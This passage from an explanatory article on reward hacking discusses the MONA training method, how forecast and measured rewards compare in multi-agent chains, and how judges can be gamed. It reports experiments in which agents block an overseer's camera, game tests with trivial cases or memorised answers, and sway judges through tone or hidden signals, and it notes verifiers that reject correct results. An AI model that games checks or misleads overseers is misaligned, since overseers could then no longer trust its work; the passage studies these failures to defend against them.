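| Push one box into a hole, watched by a camera | Blocks the camera and pushes in two boxes in 91.5% of cases | Never does so; 99.9% intended behaviour |

The 0.4 limit in the loan task follows from the 70% match with the applicant's finances, because a right decision earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1 (0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40). On a sorting problem in the coding task, the model under ordinary training tested only an already sorted list, then wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The researchers had told the model it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, so the experiment shows that the incentive exists but not how often it matters in normal use.

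Scoring every step was therefore not enough to prevent hacking. Ordinary training also used the step scores, but the later reward outweighed them. In the coding task, a full score for the tests was worth only a tenth of a full score for the code.

MONA can also prevent an agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo, which experts at first thought was a blunder. The loss need not be large if the overseer is good enough. They prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the forecast is the reward that expert would expect after taking over from that point. In 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of that time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

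In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the ideal overseer in the box-pushing task with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour from examples. The best version showed no hacking, but the agent did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that is this poor at pushing boxes has little chance to cheat, so the result is almost no evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe.

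### Forecast usefulness and measured usefulness

Whether MONA works depends on where the approval comes from. In one version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the actual decision of a frozen copy of the model that was given each summary. The agent soon learned to sway the frozen copy through tone, even though its training was still short-sighted.

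A message's effect on later agents can be measured or forecast. C3 calculates something very close to a measured score when it re-runs later agents. A forecast comes from a judge that reads the message and predicts its effect before later agents run. MASPO's judge combines measurement and forecasting.

| Message | Measured usefulness | Forecast usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits a flaw in the final grader | Rewards it | Doesn't reward it unless the judge counts on the flaw |
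| Misleads a later agent into the rewarded result | Rewards it | Doesn't reward it unless it also misleads the judge |
| Does the next agent's job | Rewards it if accuracy rises | May reward it unless the judge also considers the role |
| Helps in a way the judge can't follow | Rewards it | Misses it |
| Looks good but doesn't help | Doesn't reward it | May reward it |

Forecasting protects the chain only if the judge approves of how a message works. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer that uses a prediction market to forecast the reward each loan summary will lead to. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward, so the overseer would approve the hack without understanding it. A more accurate forecast can therefore give less protection. A local score trained on final results, as in Optimas, has the same weakness, because training raises the score of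 whatever earned a reward in the past.

Showing a judge the result can also make its review less careful. Hu and colleagues had models review programs before release, and most of the models approved more hacks when shown that the program had passed the flawed tests. This is a reason to have a judge in a chain assess a message before it sees what followed.

### Local approval can be gamed too

Those who prefer measured effect can reply that a judge has flaws too. The PROGRS example showed that a wrong solution can score well because its steps look orderly. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) argues that every component added to a reward gives the model something new to exploit. If a judge forecasts better results for long, confident messages, a planner trained on those forecasts will learn to write them, whether or not they help the solver. A measured score would reward such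 messages only while they improved the result.

The judge in MONA's coding task checked whether each test was valid and correct but not whether the tests covered the problem, so ten copies of one trivial test could earn full marks. MONA removed the extra reward for writing easy tests, but the judge's score didn't discourage them. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing code that looks up the expected answers. An agent still has an incentive to persuade the overseer that its action will help.

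Rewarding an agent for its own role can also hurt the chain. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes verifiers that reject results which already meet the goal, because they prioritise finding faults over finishing the task. Hu and colleagues likewise found that even reviewers that let through almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions. A reward based on measured effect would penalise a checker for spoiling a right answer.

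Another reader of Ought's essay suggested that people might do better to spend their limited time defining the outcome well than supervising every step. The delivery firm could fix its grader by accepting only a single final number, which is easier than reviewing every plan. But fixing known flaws doesn't remove the incentive to find others. Hu and colleagues also checked their models' programs with a stricter grader that blocked all the tricks they were studying. Among the Qwen models' programs, those that still passed mostly used memorised answers to the test cases.
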